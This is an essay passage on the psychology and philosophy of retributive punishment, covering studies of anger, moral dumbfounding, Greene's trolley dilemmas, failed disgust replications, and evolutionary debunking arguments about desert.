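Another way to change people's feelings is to describe the same crime more vividly. Michael Treadway and his colleagues asked 30 people in a brain scanner to choose punishments for harms ranging from property damage to death. Some read plain descriptions and others read gruesome ones. Vanderbilt University's *Fault trumps gruesome evidence* (2014) reports that the gruesome descriptions led to harsher punishments, but only when the offender had meant to do harm. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, followed the same pattern.

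This is good evidence that emotion can make punishment harsher, because the crime stayed the same. It doesn't show that anger is the cause, since gruesome descriptions also disgust and sadden people. A juror might also say that she learned from the details how much the victim suffered, and was right to take that into account. Her defence would be more convincing if the details had also made her harsher towards people who caused the same suffering by accident, but she may think that suffering counts only against those who intended it.

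Smith's theory predicts something like this, since his spectator considers the offender's motives before the victim's injury. A man who drops a brick from a roof by mistake may injure someone badly, but the spectator can easily imagine making the same mistake and so resents him less.

Other experiments suggest that intention does not always matter this much. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (2017), people told to share the victim's pain while reading about accidental harms wanted to punish the person responsible more than people not told to do so. They did not think the act was any more wrong. Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues found in *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* (2023) that emotional descriptions made people with autism punish accidental harm more. Treadway's result may therefore depend on who is judging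 and how much they feel for the victim.

The empathy experiment is awkward for a retributivist who trusts his wish to punish. If punishment should be in proportion to the wrong, someone who thinks the act was no worse than before has no reason to punish it more. The same research also found that participants punished people who caused harm through bad luck more than people who did the same thing without causing any, and that the gap was smaller when participants only judged how wrong the act was. Smith noticed this in his example of the frightened horse and its rider.

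These experiments test whether adding emotion to a case leads people to choose a longer sentence, and none shows that people stop wanting to punish when the emotion is removed. So they support the claim that anger and sympathy affect how much people punish, but they leave open whether a completely calm person would want to punish the carer at all.

### Agreeing on the outrage but not the bill

If anger influences how much people punish, it matters whether they can turn it into a definite amount. In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a study of punitive damages, the sums an American jury can make a company pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. They gave people eligible for jury service in Texas descriptions of companies that had injured someone. People of different ages, incomes and races largely agreed on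 how outrageous each company's behaviour was, and on how severely to punish it on a scale with a fixed top and bottom. But the amounts they chose in dollars varied widely.

Their explanation is that a sum of money has no natural upper limit, and the case gives jurors no figure to start from. Suppose two people listen to a series of noises and rate the loudness of each with any number they like. They may agree that the third noise is twice as loud as the second, even though one rates the third 20 and the other 5,000. Similarly, two jurors may be equally angry with a company that sold flammable pyjamas, but one may think a million dollars expresses that anger and the other fifty million.

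If people with equally strong feelings name very different sums, then the strength of a feeling does not determine an amount. The jurors would need some convention for turning outrage into dollars, just as von Hirsch thinks judges need one for turning blame into years. The anger of Smith's spectator, which seemed to supply the amounts missing from von Hirsch's scales of imprisonment, would not be enough to set them.

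### Is revenge sweet?

If people will pay to punish in secret, they may enjoy it. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided whether to punish someone who had betrayed their trust in a game. The striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was active when people punished. Crockett and colleagues note that this activity correlated with how much damage the punishment did.

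Activity in the striatum when people decide to punish does not establish that punishing gives them pleasure. Crockett and colleagues point out that the striatum also responds when people expect a reward much later, so the punishers might have been looking forward to a world with fewer cheats. The striatum is sometimes active when something unpleasant happens, too. Even if its activity reflects reward here, a scan taken while someone is deciding to punish is better evidence of what they expect than of how they will feel afterwards.

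Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied how people feel after punishing someone in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008). Students played a public-goods game in which one player urged everybody else to cooperate and then kept his own money. Students who were given a chance to punish him generally did, and they later felt worse than students who weren't given one. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected punishing him to make them feel better. The punishers also kept thinking about him for longer. Carlsmith and his colleagues suggested that people who can't retaliate tell themselves the matter was trivial and forget it, while retaliating makes it important.

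Because the students who could punish were chosen at random, this is much better evidence about the effects of punishment than a scan of people who chose to punish. But it concerns a stranger and a small sum of money, and a woman who sees her attacker convicted may feel quite differently. People may also still want satisfaction when they punish, since the students who made predictions expected punishment to be satisfying, and people often act on mistaken expectations.

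Part of the disappointment may come from what the offender does next. Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Mario Gollwitzer reported in 2014 that punishment satisfies people if the offender responds to its message. In their experiments, people were more satisfied when he acknowledged that he had deserved the punishment and had changed his attitude. This supports Smith's remark that a resentful person wants the offender to be sorry, and not just to suffer. It also gives the old man's daughter a reason to meet the carer, who is already sorry, before asking a court to imprison her.

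## Is moral judgement a feeling with reasons added afterwards?

The students who told Carlsmith and his colleagues that they believed in deterrence chose sentences according to what the offender deserved, so their stated reason was not the one that guided them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues that most moral judgement works this way, with people judging at once that an act is wrong and looking for reasons later, as a lawyer looks for arguments once she has a client. If he is right, a person who says the carer deserves prison may be expressing an immediate reaction rather than a conclusion reached by reasoning.

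### Haidt's model

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a verdict that appears suddenly, with a sense of good or bad, and without awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning is conscious and goes in steps. His "social intuitionist model" connects the two by six links, which are easiest to follow in a conversation. Suppose the auditor goes home and tells her husband what the carer did.

1. Intuitive judgement: as soon as she saw the withdrawals, the carer's conduct struck her as vile.
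2. Reasoning after the fact: her husband asks why it is so much worse than shoplifting, and she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts these arguments to him. Haidt thinks that if they work, they do so by giving him an intuition of his own, perhaps because he pictures the old man, and not by force of logic.
4. Social persuasion: her husband may come to share her view simply because she is his wife and she holds it.
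5. Reasoned judgement: she might argue herself out of her first reaction by logic alone.
6. Private reflection: she might imagine being the carer, ill and frightened, and feel a pity that competes with her anger.

Haidt thinks people mostly use the first four links. They rarely reason their way past a strong intuition, and when they do, the intuition tends to remain beneath the new judgement. In his model, a person's reasoning can change moral judgements, but mainly other people's. He presents the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not an established fact, and as a description of how people judge, not how they should.

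Earlier psychologists had found that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief explains the opposition. Haidt points out that the opposition may have produced the belief. This is a good objection, but it also applies to some of his own evidence. He and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's verdicts depended more on how much watching the act would bother them than on whether they believed it was harmful. But someone who already thinks it wrong to defile the flag would be bothered by watching someone do it.

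### Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence for the model comes from interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia, reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard three stories and received two odd requests. One story, about a man who might steal a drug to save his wife, was meant to prompt ordinary reasoning. The other two were about cannibalism and incest. One of the requests was to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it.

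In the incest story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are on holiday in France and decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they said the siblings would be hurt, he reminded them that nobody was. Many ended by saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20 per cent of the students said at the start that the act was OK, and 32 per cent did at the end.

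If a verdict stays in place after all the reasons for it have gone, it can't have depended on them, but this holds only if the reasons really have gone. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never believed that the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable they found various parts of the story, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the two or those close to them (20).

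In a second study, 28 students went through an interview like the original one, and 21 of them condemned the act. They could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer then reminded them of the precautions and said it was a given that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from about two per student to fewer than one for every three students. During the interview, 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had contradicted themselves explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

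The students had even dropped reasons that the interviewer had not rebutted. A student who thinks the act was wrong because it *could* have hurt the people involved can still think so after learning that it didn't. If a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone, we can still blame him for driving drunk.

Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over a semester to find out how many had no reason for condemning Julie and Mark. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of these condemned it anyway. When an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, one withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one man of the 53 who still condemned the act without a reason.

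### Having a reason and using it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. They imagine a man who doesn't want to go swimming because it's too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, he says "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided not to go.

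They asked 110 people about Julie and Mark, and 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When they left out everyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or on norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they instead left out only those who had also mentioned that reason unprompted, 52 people remained and eight were dumbfounded. The second method seems fairer, because more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the act had also agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it, so agreeing with a reason had not, at least for them, led to condemnation.

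However, people may rely on a reason without writing it on a questionnaire, so the stricter test may count too many of them as dumbfounded. Even so, it counted only eight in 110 people, for a story that Haidt and his colleagues wrote to dumbfound them. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reported rates of 20 and 16 per cent in two earlier computer tasks, before any such exclusions. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reported some dumbfounding among people in China, India and the Middle East. Dumbfounding therefore appears to be real and fairly widespread, but much less common than the original interviews suggested.

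The two sides also disagree about what counts as a reason. Royzman and colleagues treat "incest is just wrong" as a clumsy statement of a principle, whereas McHugh and colleagues have usually treated such remarks as a sign of dumbfounding. The same question arises when someone hears that prison would deter nobody and reform nobody, but still says that the carer just deserves it. A retributivist thinks that desert is the reason to punish her and never relied on deterrence or reform, though he may sound like a student who has run out of arguments.

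Royzman and colleagues admit that some students may have started from the conviction that the act was wrong and inferred that Julie and Mark would suffer. Haidt could reply that this is the kind of after-the-fact reasoning he had in mind, and it probably does happen. But those students sincerely believed in the harm, so they were not holding on to a verdict they knew they could not support.

### Quick verdicts without feelings

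Even a person who can give no reason for a moral judgement need not be relying on an emotion. They may be applying a rule they have learned but cannot put into words. English speakers, for example, know at once that "three big red balls" sounds right and "three red big balls" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule and nobody feels revulsion at the wrong order.

Some moral judgements seem to be feelings with reasons added afterwards. Hauser (2007) reports that people's verdicts on a set of dilemmas fitted the principle of double effect, roughly the idea that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Most of these people could not justify their verdicts. If they were applying the principle unconsciously, they had a kind of reason for their verdicts from the start.

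Haidt says that intuitions are a form of cognition, and that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* separates two claims in his model, that reasoning follows judgement and that intuitive or emotional responses guide judgement. Dumbfounding bears mainly on the claim about reasoning. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. This suggests that explaining a verdict takes more effort than reaching it, as would also be true of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

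### Greene and the footbridge

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks that feelings produce some moral judgements and calculation produces others. He uses two dilemmas that philosophers invented. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you may. In the second, you are on a footbridge beside a large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people say you may not, although this too would kill one person to save five.

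Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, suggests that the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an alarm-like emotional response, because our ancestors lived with close-range violence long before they could reason abstractly. Turning a switch doesn't set off this response, so people can compare how many lives each choice would save. On this two-process theory, deontological judgements, which forbid an act despite its benefits, tend to come from emotion, while judgements that favour the best outcome rely more on controlled reasoning.

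Philosophers have tried to justify the difference by saying that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, which Kant forbids. Greene answers with a case by Judith Jarvis Thomson in which the side track loops back to the five, so the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. Turning the switch uses this man as a means too, but most people would still do it.

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while those people considered dilemmas of both kinds. *Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann, 2018) reports that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions that researchers associate with emotion, and cases like the switch produced more in regions linked to reasoning. Each of the two experiments had only nine people. The scans compared kinds of dilemma, so they could show that the footbridge is more upsetting to think about, but not that being upset produces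 the verdict.

The response times seemed to help with this. If people who approve of pushing the stranger have to overcome an alarm, they should take longer to answer than people who refuse, and on average they did. But in 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues looked at the dilemmas one by one. Some in the footbridge group were hardly dilemmas. In one, an architect wonders whether to push his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly said no to such cases, which lowered the group's average time for refusals. When McGuire's team removed a few of them, the difference in response times disappeared, and Greene accepted the criticism.

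He already had a better experiment from 2008, in which he and his colleagues gave people a second task, watching for a particular digit on a screen, while they considered hard dilemmas. The second task slowed people down when they approved of killing one person to save more, but not when they refused. It did not make them approve less often, though we might expect it to if approval depended on a kind of effort that the task interrupted. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay later pooled many sets of response times and found that neither answer took longer at the point where a person was equally likely to give either.

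Counting lives probably also involves emotion. Someone who turns the switch presumably does so because he cares about the five. Greene grants that every moral judgement may need some emotion, but thinks the emotion behind cost-benefit judgements works like a currency, which can be weighed against other things, rather than like an alarm. Heinzelmann replies that the evidence fits at least as well with the view that emotion determines both kinds of moral judgement. Greene counts the wish to punish people regardless of the benefits among the alarms, and draws a conclusion about retribution from this, but the people in the brain scans were judging trolley cases, not deciding on punishments.

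### Disgust

In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to change people's feelings about an act without changing the act. They told hypnotised people they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The people then read short accounts of misdeeds such as bribery, and judged them more harshly when the account contained their word. Another account described a student called Dan who organised discussions and tried to choose topics that would interest everybody. A few people who had felt the pang still condemned him, and one explained that he just seemed to be up to something.

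Dan's case is a good example of reasoning after the fact. But most people did not think he had done anything seriously wrong, so the pang mainly made bad acts seem somewhat worse.

In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues ran four experiments in which they made people feel disgusted. Some people filled in questionnaires near a bin treated with a foul-smelling spray or at a filthy desk, while others recalled something disgusting or watched a revolting film clip. Disgusted people made harsher moral judgements. In three of the experiments, the effect was stronger among people who said they paid close attention to their bodies.

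Later attempts to repeat such results mostly failed. David Johnson and his colleagues repeated the experiment on disgusting memories with more than a thousand people and found no effect, even in people who were attentive to their bodies. In 2020 eleven laboratories repeated another well-known experiment, in which a bitter drink had made people's moral judgements more severe, and also found no effect.

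In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin published a meta-analysis of 50 studies testing whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. On average, it made them harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if disgust had no effect. Even this may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for that, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is practically zero.

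Corrections of this kind involve some guesswork, so a very small effect may exist. But these experiments were the most direct evidence that feelings alone can produce moral condemnation, and very little of that evidence remains. The evidence about anger in the previous section is somewhat better, though it concerns how much people punish, not whether they think an act is wrong.

### Changing one's mind

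If reasons were only an afterthought, good ones should have no more effect than bad ones. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 using the story of Julie and Mark. Some people read a poor argument in the pair's defence, that their making love put more love into the world. Others read a better one, that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, and so is no guide when the couple use contraception. Those who read the better argument were more tolerant of the act than those who read the poor one if they had to wait two minutes before answering, but not if they had to answer at once.

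Haidt could say that the better argument worked by giving people a new intuition, as his third link allows. He would then need to explain why it did this more effectively than the poor one, and only after people had time to think. The natural explanation is that they noticed it was a better argument.

Reasons can make people harsher too. Stanley et al. found that people judged taboo acts more severely when their attention was drawn to harm the acts might have caused but did not. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, the largest with 503 people, that compared people who thought about their reasons with people who relied on intuition. Those who thought about their reasons were more inclined to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. This fits poorly with Greene's view, since he would expect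 reflection to weaken people's respect for a rule against harming.

Reasoning may also have shaped an intuition years before anyone measures it. Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that some automatic judgements come from earlier reasoning that has become habitual. For example, a woman who gave up meat because of an argument about factory farms may now recoil from a steak before she has had time to think. A psychologist who timed her would find that the reaction came first, and could miss the earlier reasoning that led to it.

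### How much is left?

Feelings accompany much moral judgement, and people who condemn an act usually say that it would bother them. People also often give reasons that did not lead them to their judgement. Neither fact shows that feelings produce moral judgements, since people may apply a principle without noticing it.

The disgust experiments are only a partial test, because they used feelings unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell. Perhaps only the anger that a theft itself arouses makes us think it wrong. This is as hard to test as whether provoked players punish out of anger, because anything that makes people angrier about the theft also gives them a reason to condemn it. Psychologists have therefore studied people with blunted emotions to see whether they still make the usual judgements.

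Even if the auditor's anger produces her verdict, both would fade if she learned that the money was a gift. Haidt can say that the news would give her a new intuition, but it would do so by removing her reason for blaming the carer. Her anger therefore depended on that reason, whether or not she could have stated it when her husband asked.

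## Does an emotional origin discredit retribution?

Even if psychologists proved that only anger makes the auditor want the carer to suffer, the carer might still deserve to suffer. A man who came to believe because of a dream that Canberra is the capital of Australia would be right, but he would have no good reason for his belief, because dreams are not a reliable source of such facts. So a retributivist who relies on angry reactions needs to show that anger, unlike dreaming, is a way of finding out what people deserve.

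### Nietzsche and ressentiment

Friedrich Nietzsche thought it was closer to self-deception. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he uses the French word *ressentiment* for the grudge that weak people hold against those who are stronger and happier. Since the weak can't take revenge, he argues, they imagine it and call it justice. He quotes Thomas Aquinas, who thought that the blessed in heaven will see the torments of the damned and enjoy their own bliss all the more. The hero of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* warns his friends to distrust everyone with a strong urge to punish.

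Nietzsche argues in the *Genealogy* that powerful rulers made laws partly to restrain people who wanted revenge, so he does not think courts grew out of this grudge. He traces punishment to ancient creditors, who accepted the pleasure of hurting a debtor when they could not get their money back. He therefore thinks punishment began in cruelty, but that ressentiment explains much of the moral satisfaction people take in it.

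The charge probably fits some of the people who want the carer in prison, such as a neighbour who always envied her and is delighted by her disgrace. It doesn't obviously fit the auditor, who had never heard of her before. A bad motive also doesn't make an accusation false, since a jealous colleague may report a real fraud. But we can check the accounts for fraud, whereas it is hard to check whether the carer deserves to suffer without relying on somebody's reaction to what she did. If every such reaction came from envy or cruelty, we would have little reliable basis for judging what she deserves.

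### Moore's argument from guilt

Michael Moore looked for a reaction that Nietzsche could not dismiss in this way. His essay "The Moral Worth of Retribution" (1987) uses a story from Dostoevsky in which a small boy throws a stone and hurts a general's favourite hound. The general sets his pack on the boy and makes the boy's mother watch. Most readers think the general deserves to suffer for this, whether or not his suffering would do any good. Moore treats such judgements as evidence for retributivism, much as observations are evidence for a scientific theory.

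Moore admits our reactions when we judge other people may come partly from fear, envy or sadism. So he asks us to imagine having committed the crime ourselves. His example is Richard Herrin, a Yale graduate who in 1977 killed his girlfriend with a hammer while she slept, because she wanted to leave him. Moore hopes that if he had done this he would feel "guilty unto death", and would think no punishment could be more than he deserved.

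You can't envy yourself, and guilt does not seem to be a vice, since we would think even worse of a killer who felt none. Moore therefore trusts the judgement that comes with the guilt. He then argues that if you would deserve punishment for such a killing, so does Herrin. Excusing him from a standard you apply to yourself would be condescending, because it would treat him as less of a moral agent than you.

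Rodogno's *Guilt, Anger, and Retribution* (2010) holds that this kind of argument needs two premises. The first is that feeling guilty typically involves judging that one deserves punishment. The second is that people who feel guilty after doing wrong are more virtuous, or at least less vicious, than people who do not. Rodogno thinks the first is false and sees no particularly good grounds for the second.

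The first premise is doubtful even in the carer's case. If you had robbed the old man, you might lie awake, long to pay the money back and dread meeting his daughter. You could feel all this without thinking you ought to go to prison, just as Königs could feel guilty about his neighbour's cat without wanting anyone to hurt him.

The second is more plausible, but it may not help Moore. A carer who feels guilty is better than one who shrugs, because her guilt shows that she cares about the old man. Another carer might be equally horrified by what she did and spend years making amends, but never think about whether she should suffer. She does not seem any worse than the guilty carer. If she isn't, we admire guilty people for their concern for the victim, and the belief that they deserve pain may only accompany it.

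Nietzsche would not have trusted guilt either, because he thought a bad conscience was cruelty that people turn on themselves when society stops them from hurting others. That is too sweeping, but guilt is sometimes misplaced. If a child runs in front of a careful driver's car and is killed, the driver may feel for years that he deserves to suffer. We tell him he is wrong because he was not at fault, so we are using our judgement about fault to correct his guilt.

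This raises a more general doubt about treating emotions as evidence of moral facts. The auditor's indignation rests on her belief that the carer cheated a dependent man. If it also rests on a belief that cheats deserve to suffer, it can't be further evidence for that belief. If it doesn't, we need some reason to think that indignation responds to what people deserve. We can check our eyesight with a ruler, but we have no independent way to measure what the carer deserves.

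Moore can reply that we also check observations against other observations. Perhaps we can trust our judgements about desert if informed people keep making them after calm reflection. It then matters how many people make them. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, gave about 900 people a simplified description of a criminal case to test two of Moore's claims. Their results seem to count against his claim that retributive judgements are pervasive, and were mixed on his claim that desert alone is enough to justify punishment. The study used only one case, but a retributivist shouldn't take universal agreement for granted.

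Even if people agreed that wrongdoers ought to suffer, their agreement would not show that they were right if it had some other explanation. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people could neither make sense of this principle nor give it up. He concluded that we should stop trying to justify it and instead explain biologically why people have the feelings behind it.

### Greene's argument

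Greene develops this idea into a debunking argument. The title of his essay, *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, comes from Nietzsche's remark that Kant wrote against the scholars in support of popular prejudice, but in a way only scholars could follow. Greene thinks Kant's theory of punishment is an example of this.

He compares philosophers like Kant to a woman called Alice, who goes on many dates and explains afterwards that one man was witty and another was self-absorbed. You notice that she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. You don't need to examine what she says about wit to suspect that she is rationalising. It is enough that height predicts her verdicts and has nothing to do with the reasons she gives. Greene thinks that anger predicts retributive verdicts in the same way. His argument goes roughly like this:

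1. People judge that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whatever good it does, because wrongdoing makes them angry.
2. This anger evolved because punishing people who failed to cooperate kept cooperation going, which helped the punishers to spread their genes.
3. It would have evolved for this reason whether or not anyone deserves to suffer, so it would be a coincidence if it tracked desert.
4. We have no reason to believe in such a coincidence, and we know that people often invent justifications for what they feel.
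5. So retributivism is probably a rationalisation of anger, and the fact that it seems true is not good evidence for it.

Greene notes that evolution seems to have given us a direct desire to punish, rather than making us want the benefits of cooperation and leaving us to work out that punishment secures them. He calls this desire a blunt instrument because it persists when punishing does no good. Kant could have said that God gave us emotions that agree with the moral law. A modern philosopher who doesn't want to invoke God needs another explanation for that agreement.

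A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Faul (2025), in *Retributive Emotions and Retributive Intuitions*, gives the example of a man who sees a flying saucer on an evening walk. His friend reminds him that he took a pill that morning which makes people see flying saucers at ten o'clock, and it is now ten. A real saucer could be overhead, but he no longer has any reason to think so.

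### Does anger produce the judgement?

The first premise contains two claims, that people punish for retributive reasons and that anger makes them do so. Decent evidence supports the first. In an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov that Greene describes, people considered whether to fine a company whose flu vaccine had killed a child. Each person judged more than one version of the case. In one, a fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine. In another, it would lead the company to stop making the vaccine, which did more good than harm and which no other company could make. Most people said the fine should be the same in both.

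More recently, a journal invited researchers to test the idea that people are intuitive retributivists, and published nine papers with methods registered in advance. The editorial, *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?*, combined the main results and found a small to medium effect in favour of retribution, but the individual results varied. In one study, children of about nine thought that retributive responses by a teacher were no more appropriate than responses meant to do some good. Greene could answer that a disposition may be innate and still appear late, as sexual desire does. In another study, people chose lighter sentences for an offender who understood that he had done wrong, whether or not he had suffered. They chose harsher sentences when he didn't understand, especially if he had suffered little. They seem to have cared more about making the offender understand that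 he had done wrong than about the suffering itself.

Zisman and Rehren (2024), in *The Problems of Empirically-Informed Arguments for and against Retributivism*, are more sceptical. They argue that much of the research could not have tested whether retribution is people's main motive, and that the studies that could test this point to a mixture of motives, including concern for consequences. This is compatible with the editorial's result, because retribution can be the strongest motive on average without being the only one.

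The evidence that anger is responsible is much weaker. Greene cites the Texas study of punitive damages by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, in which average ratings of how outrageous a company's behavior was and how severely it should be punished correlated at 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But a correlation that high may mean that people were answering nearly the same question twice, because calling an act outrageous already implies that it merits a strong response.

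He has better evidence in an experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, who let people pay to punish a selfish player in a game. Some people decided how much to spend on punishing "subject #4", while others decided before drawing the selfish player's number. Drawing a player's number doesn't make him deserve more punishment, but people punished the identified player almost twice as much on average, and they reported more anger and blame toward him. Like Treadway's experiment with gruesome descriptions, this suggests that feelings affect how much people punish. A retributivist can agree that the extra punishment was a mistake and still think that selfish players deserve some.

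Faul argues that retributive intuitions do not require anger. He describes two worlds that contain the same amount of happiness and suffering. In one, good people suffer and cruel people are happy, and in the other it is the reverse. The second world seems better, and Faul says his state of mind when he judges this is nothing like anger.

However, the first world differs from the second in two ways, since its innocent people are miserable and its cruel people are happy. We might prefer the second world only because we can't bear what happens to the innocent, or because we think good people should come first when there isn't enough happiness for everyone. To test the belief that the guilty should suffer, we would have to leave the good people out and compare a world in which a thousand retired torturers are miserable with one in which they are content. Some people will still prefer the world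 in which the torturers are miserable, but those who notice that they relish this preference will be less sure that anger has nothing to do with it.

A calm judgement may also come from past anger. The auditor may have learned as a child, from her own anger and other people's, that cheats ought to suffer, and may now believe it without feeling anything. Faul's point is therefore stronger against the claim that people must be angry to make retributive judgements than against the claim that they would not make them if human beings had never been angry.

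### Would it be a coincidence?

Greene's evolutionary premise is plausible, but nobody has established it. In Fehr and Gaechter's public-goods game, 59 per cent of players were contributing nothing by the last round when they couldn't punish each other. When they could, 39 per cent contributed everything they had. Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, points out that people punished just as often in the last round, when nobody could still benefit. He calls this only a small piece of evidence about evolution, and says it mainly illustrates how anger could have helped. The economist and philosopher Francesco Guala has found little sign that people in small societies give up much to punish free riders, and thinks they are more likely to gossip about them or avoid them.

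A retributivist gains little from these doubts, because any other history that explained our anger without mentioning desert would be just as troubling. The ability to count is different. A mother who knows that only two of her three children have come back from the river is better off because one of them really is missing, so evolution would have tended to favor counting correctly. But punishing free riders was useful because they dislike losing things, and it would have been useful whether or not they deserved the loss.

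Anger may reliably pick out people who have deliberately taken advantage of others, but that doesn't show that these people deserve to suffer. Someone could reply that they are exactly the people who deserve punishment, so it is no mysterious coincidence that anger matches what people deserve. But this reply assumes that such people deserve to suffer, which is what the anger was supposed to be evidence for.

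The sentimentalist has a better reply. If deserving punishment just means being someone people would be angry at from an impartial point of view, anger and desert will match however anger evolved. Greene acknowledges this possibility and says he is arguing against rationalists, who think reason can discover what people deserve independently of what anybody feels. So his argument could succeed against Kant but not against a follower of Smith. The follower of Smith must accept, however, that if human beings had evolved without anger, the carer would not have deserved punishment. He would also need to show that an impartial spectator would want her to suffer, and not only to be sorry.

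### Berker and Kahane

The American philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that the neuroscience in Greene's work does not support his moral conclusions. He was writing mainly about the trolley cases. Greene thinks we object to pushing the stranger because it is violence at close quarters, and that closeness is morally irrelevant. Berker replies that no brain scan could show that closeness is irrelevant. We have to judge that ourselves, and once we have, it does not matter which part of the brain was active.

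Greene cites scans in which unfair offers in a bargaining game increased activity in the insula, a region associated with anger and disgust. Even if the scans proved that anger made people reject the offers, we would still have to ask whether anger is a good guide to punishment. It is hard to name an irrelevant factor that anger responds to. It responds to a past wrong, but retributivists think a past wrong is a reason to punish even when punishment does no good, so calling it irrelevant just denies their view.

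Greene's evolutionary argument does not depend on the scans, so Berker's main objection does not apply to it. But it faces a second objection, which the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane pressed in 2011. We probably think that pain is bad because animals that hated pain avoided injury and lived longer. They would have evolved to hate it whether or not it was really bad. If this kind of history discredits retributive intuitions, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad, and a consequentialist who can't say that pain is bad has no objection to sending the carer to prison.

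Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied that evolution would hardly have made us care equally about everyone, so the principle that each person's good matters equally can't be an evolved prejudice. This is a good point about impartiality, but the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in, so it can't by itself show that pain is bad.

Greene faces a similar difficulty with one of his own examples. He says he would never claim that loving an adopted child is wrong just because the love is a by-product of evolution. He claims only that evolutionary by-products are unlikely to match an independent moral truth. But by that reasoning, a father who thinks his adopted daughter's happiness matters for its own sake has no better evidence for his view than the retributivist has for retribution.

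### Pinocchio and the bullies

Wiegman tries to debunk retribution without debunking everything else. He distinguishes between motives directed at a future outcome and motives that respond to what has already happened. A rat that presses a bar for food will press it less once it has had enough of that food, because it wants the outcome. Anger instead makes an action seem worth doing because of what someone did, even if nothing good will come of it. Wiegman thinks this distinction matters more than Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning, because a thoughtful judge can weigh desert against other considerations, and a robot with a simple alarm that made it destroy any doomsday device would be doing what consequentialists want.

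Wiegman imagines that Geppetto builds a scrawny cyborg called Pinocchio and expects other boys to bully him. If Pinocchio fights back, they will learn to pick on somebody else. But Pinocchio can't always foresee this, and each fight will hurt. So Geppetto gives him an urge to resist that does not depend on what he expects to gain. Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting bullies is valuable in itself. Wiegman thinks that if Pinocchio found out why he had the urge, he should stop treating it as evidence for this belief.

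Our anger resembles Pinocchio's urge. It makes punishment seem valuable apart from its consequences, but if the evolutionary story is right, it does so because of those consequences. Whether punishment deters free riders has no bearing on whether it would be valuable if it deterred nobody, so Wiegman concludes that anger can't be evidence of that further value. He adds that Pinocchio may still be wise to follow his urge. Similarly, a court might do well to sentence people according to what they seem to deserve, if this has good results.

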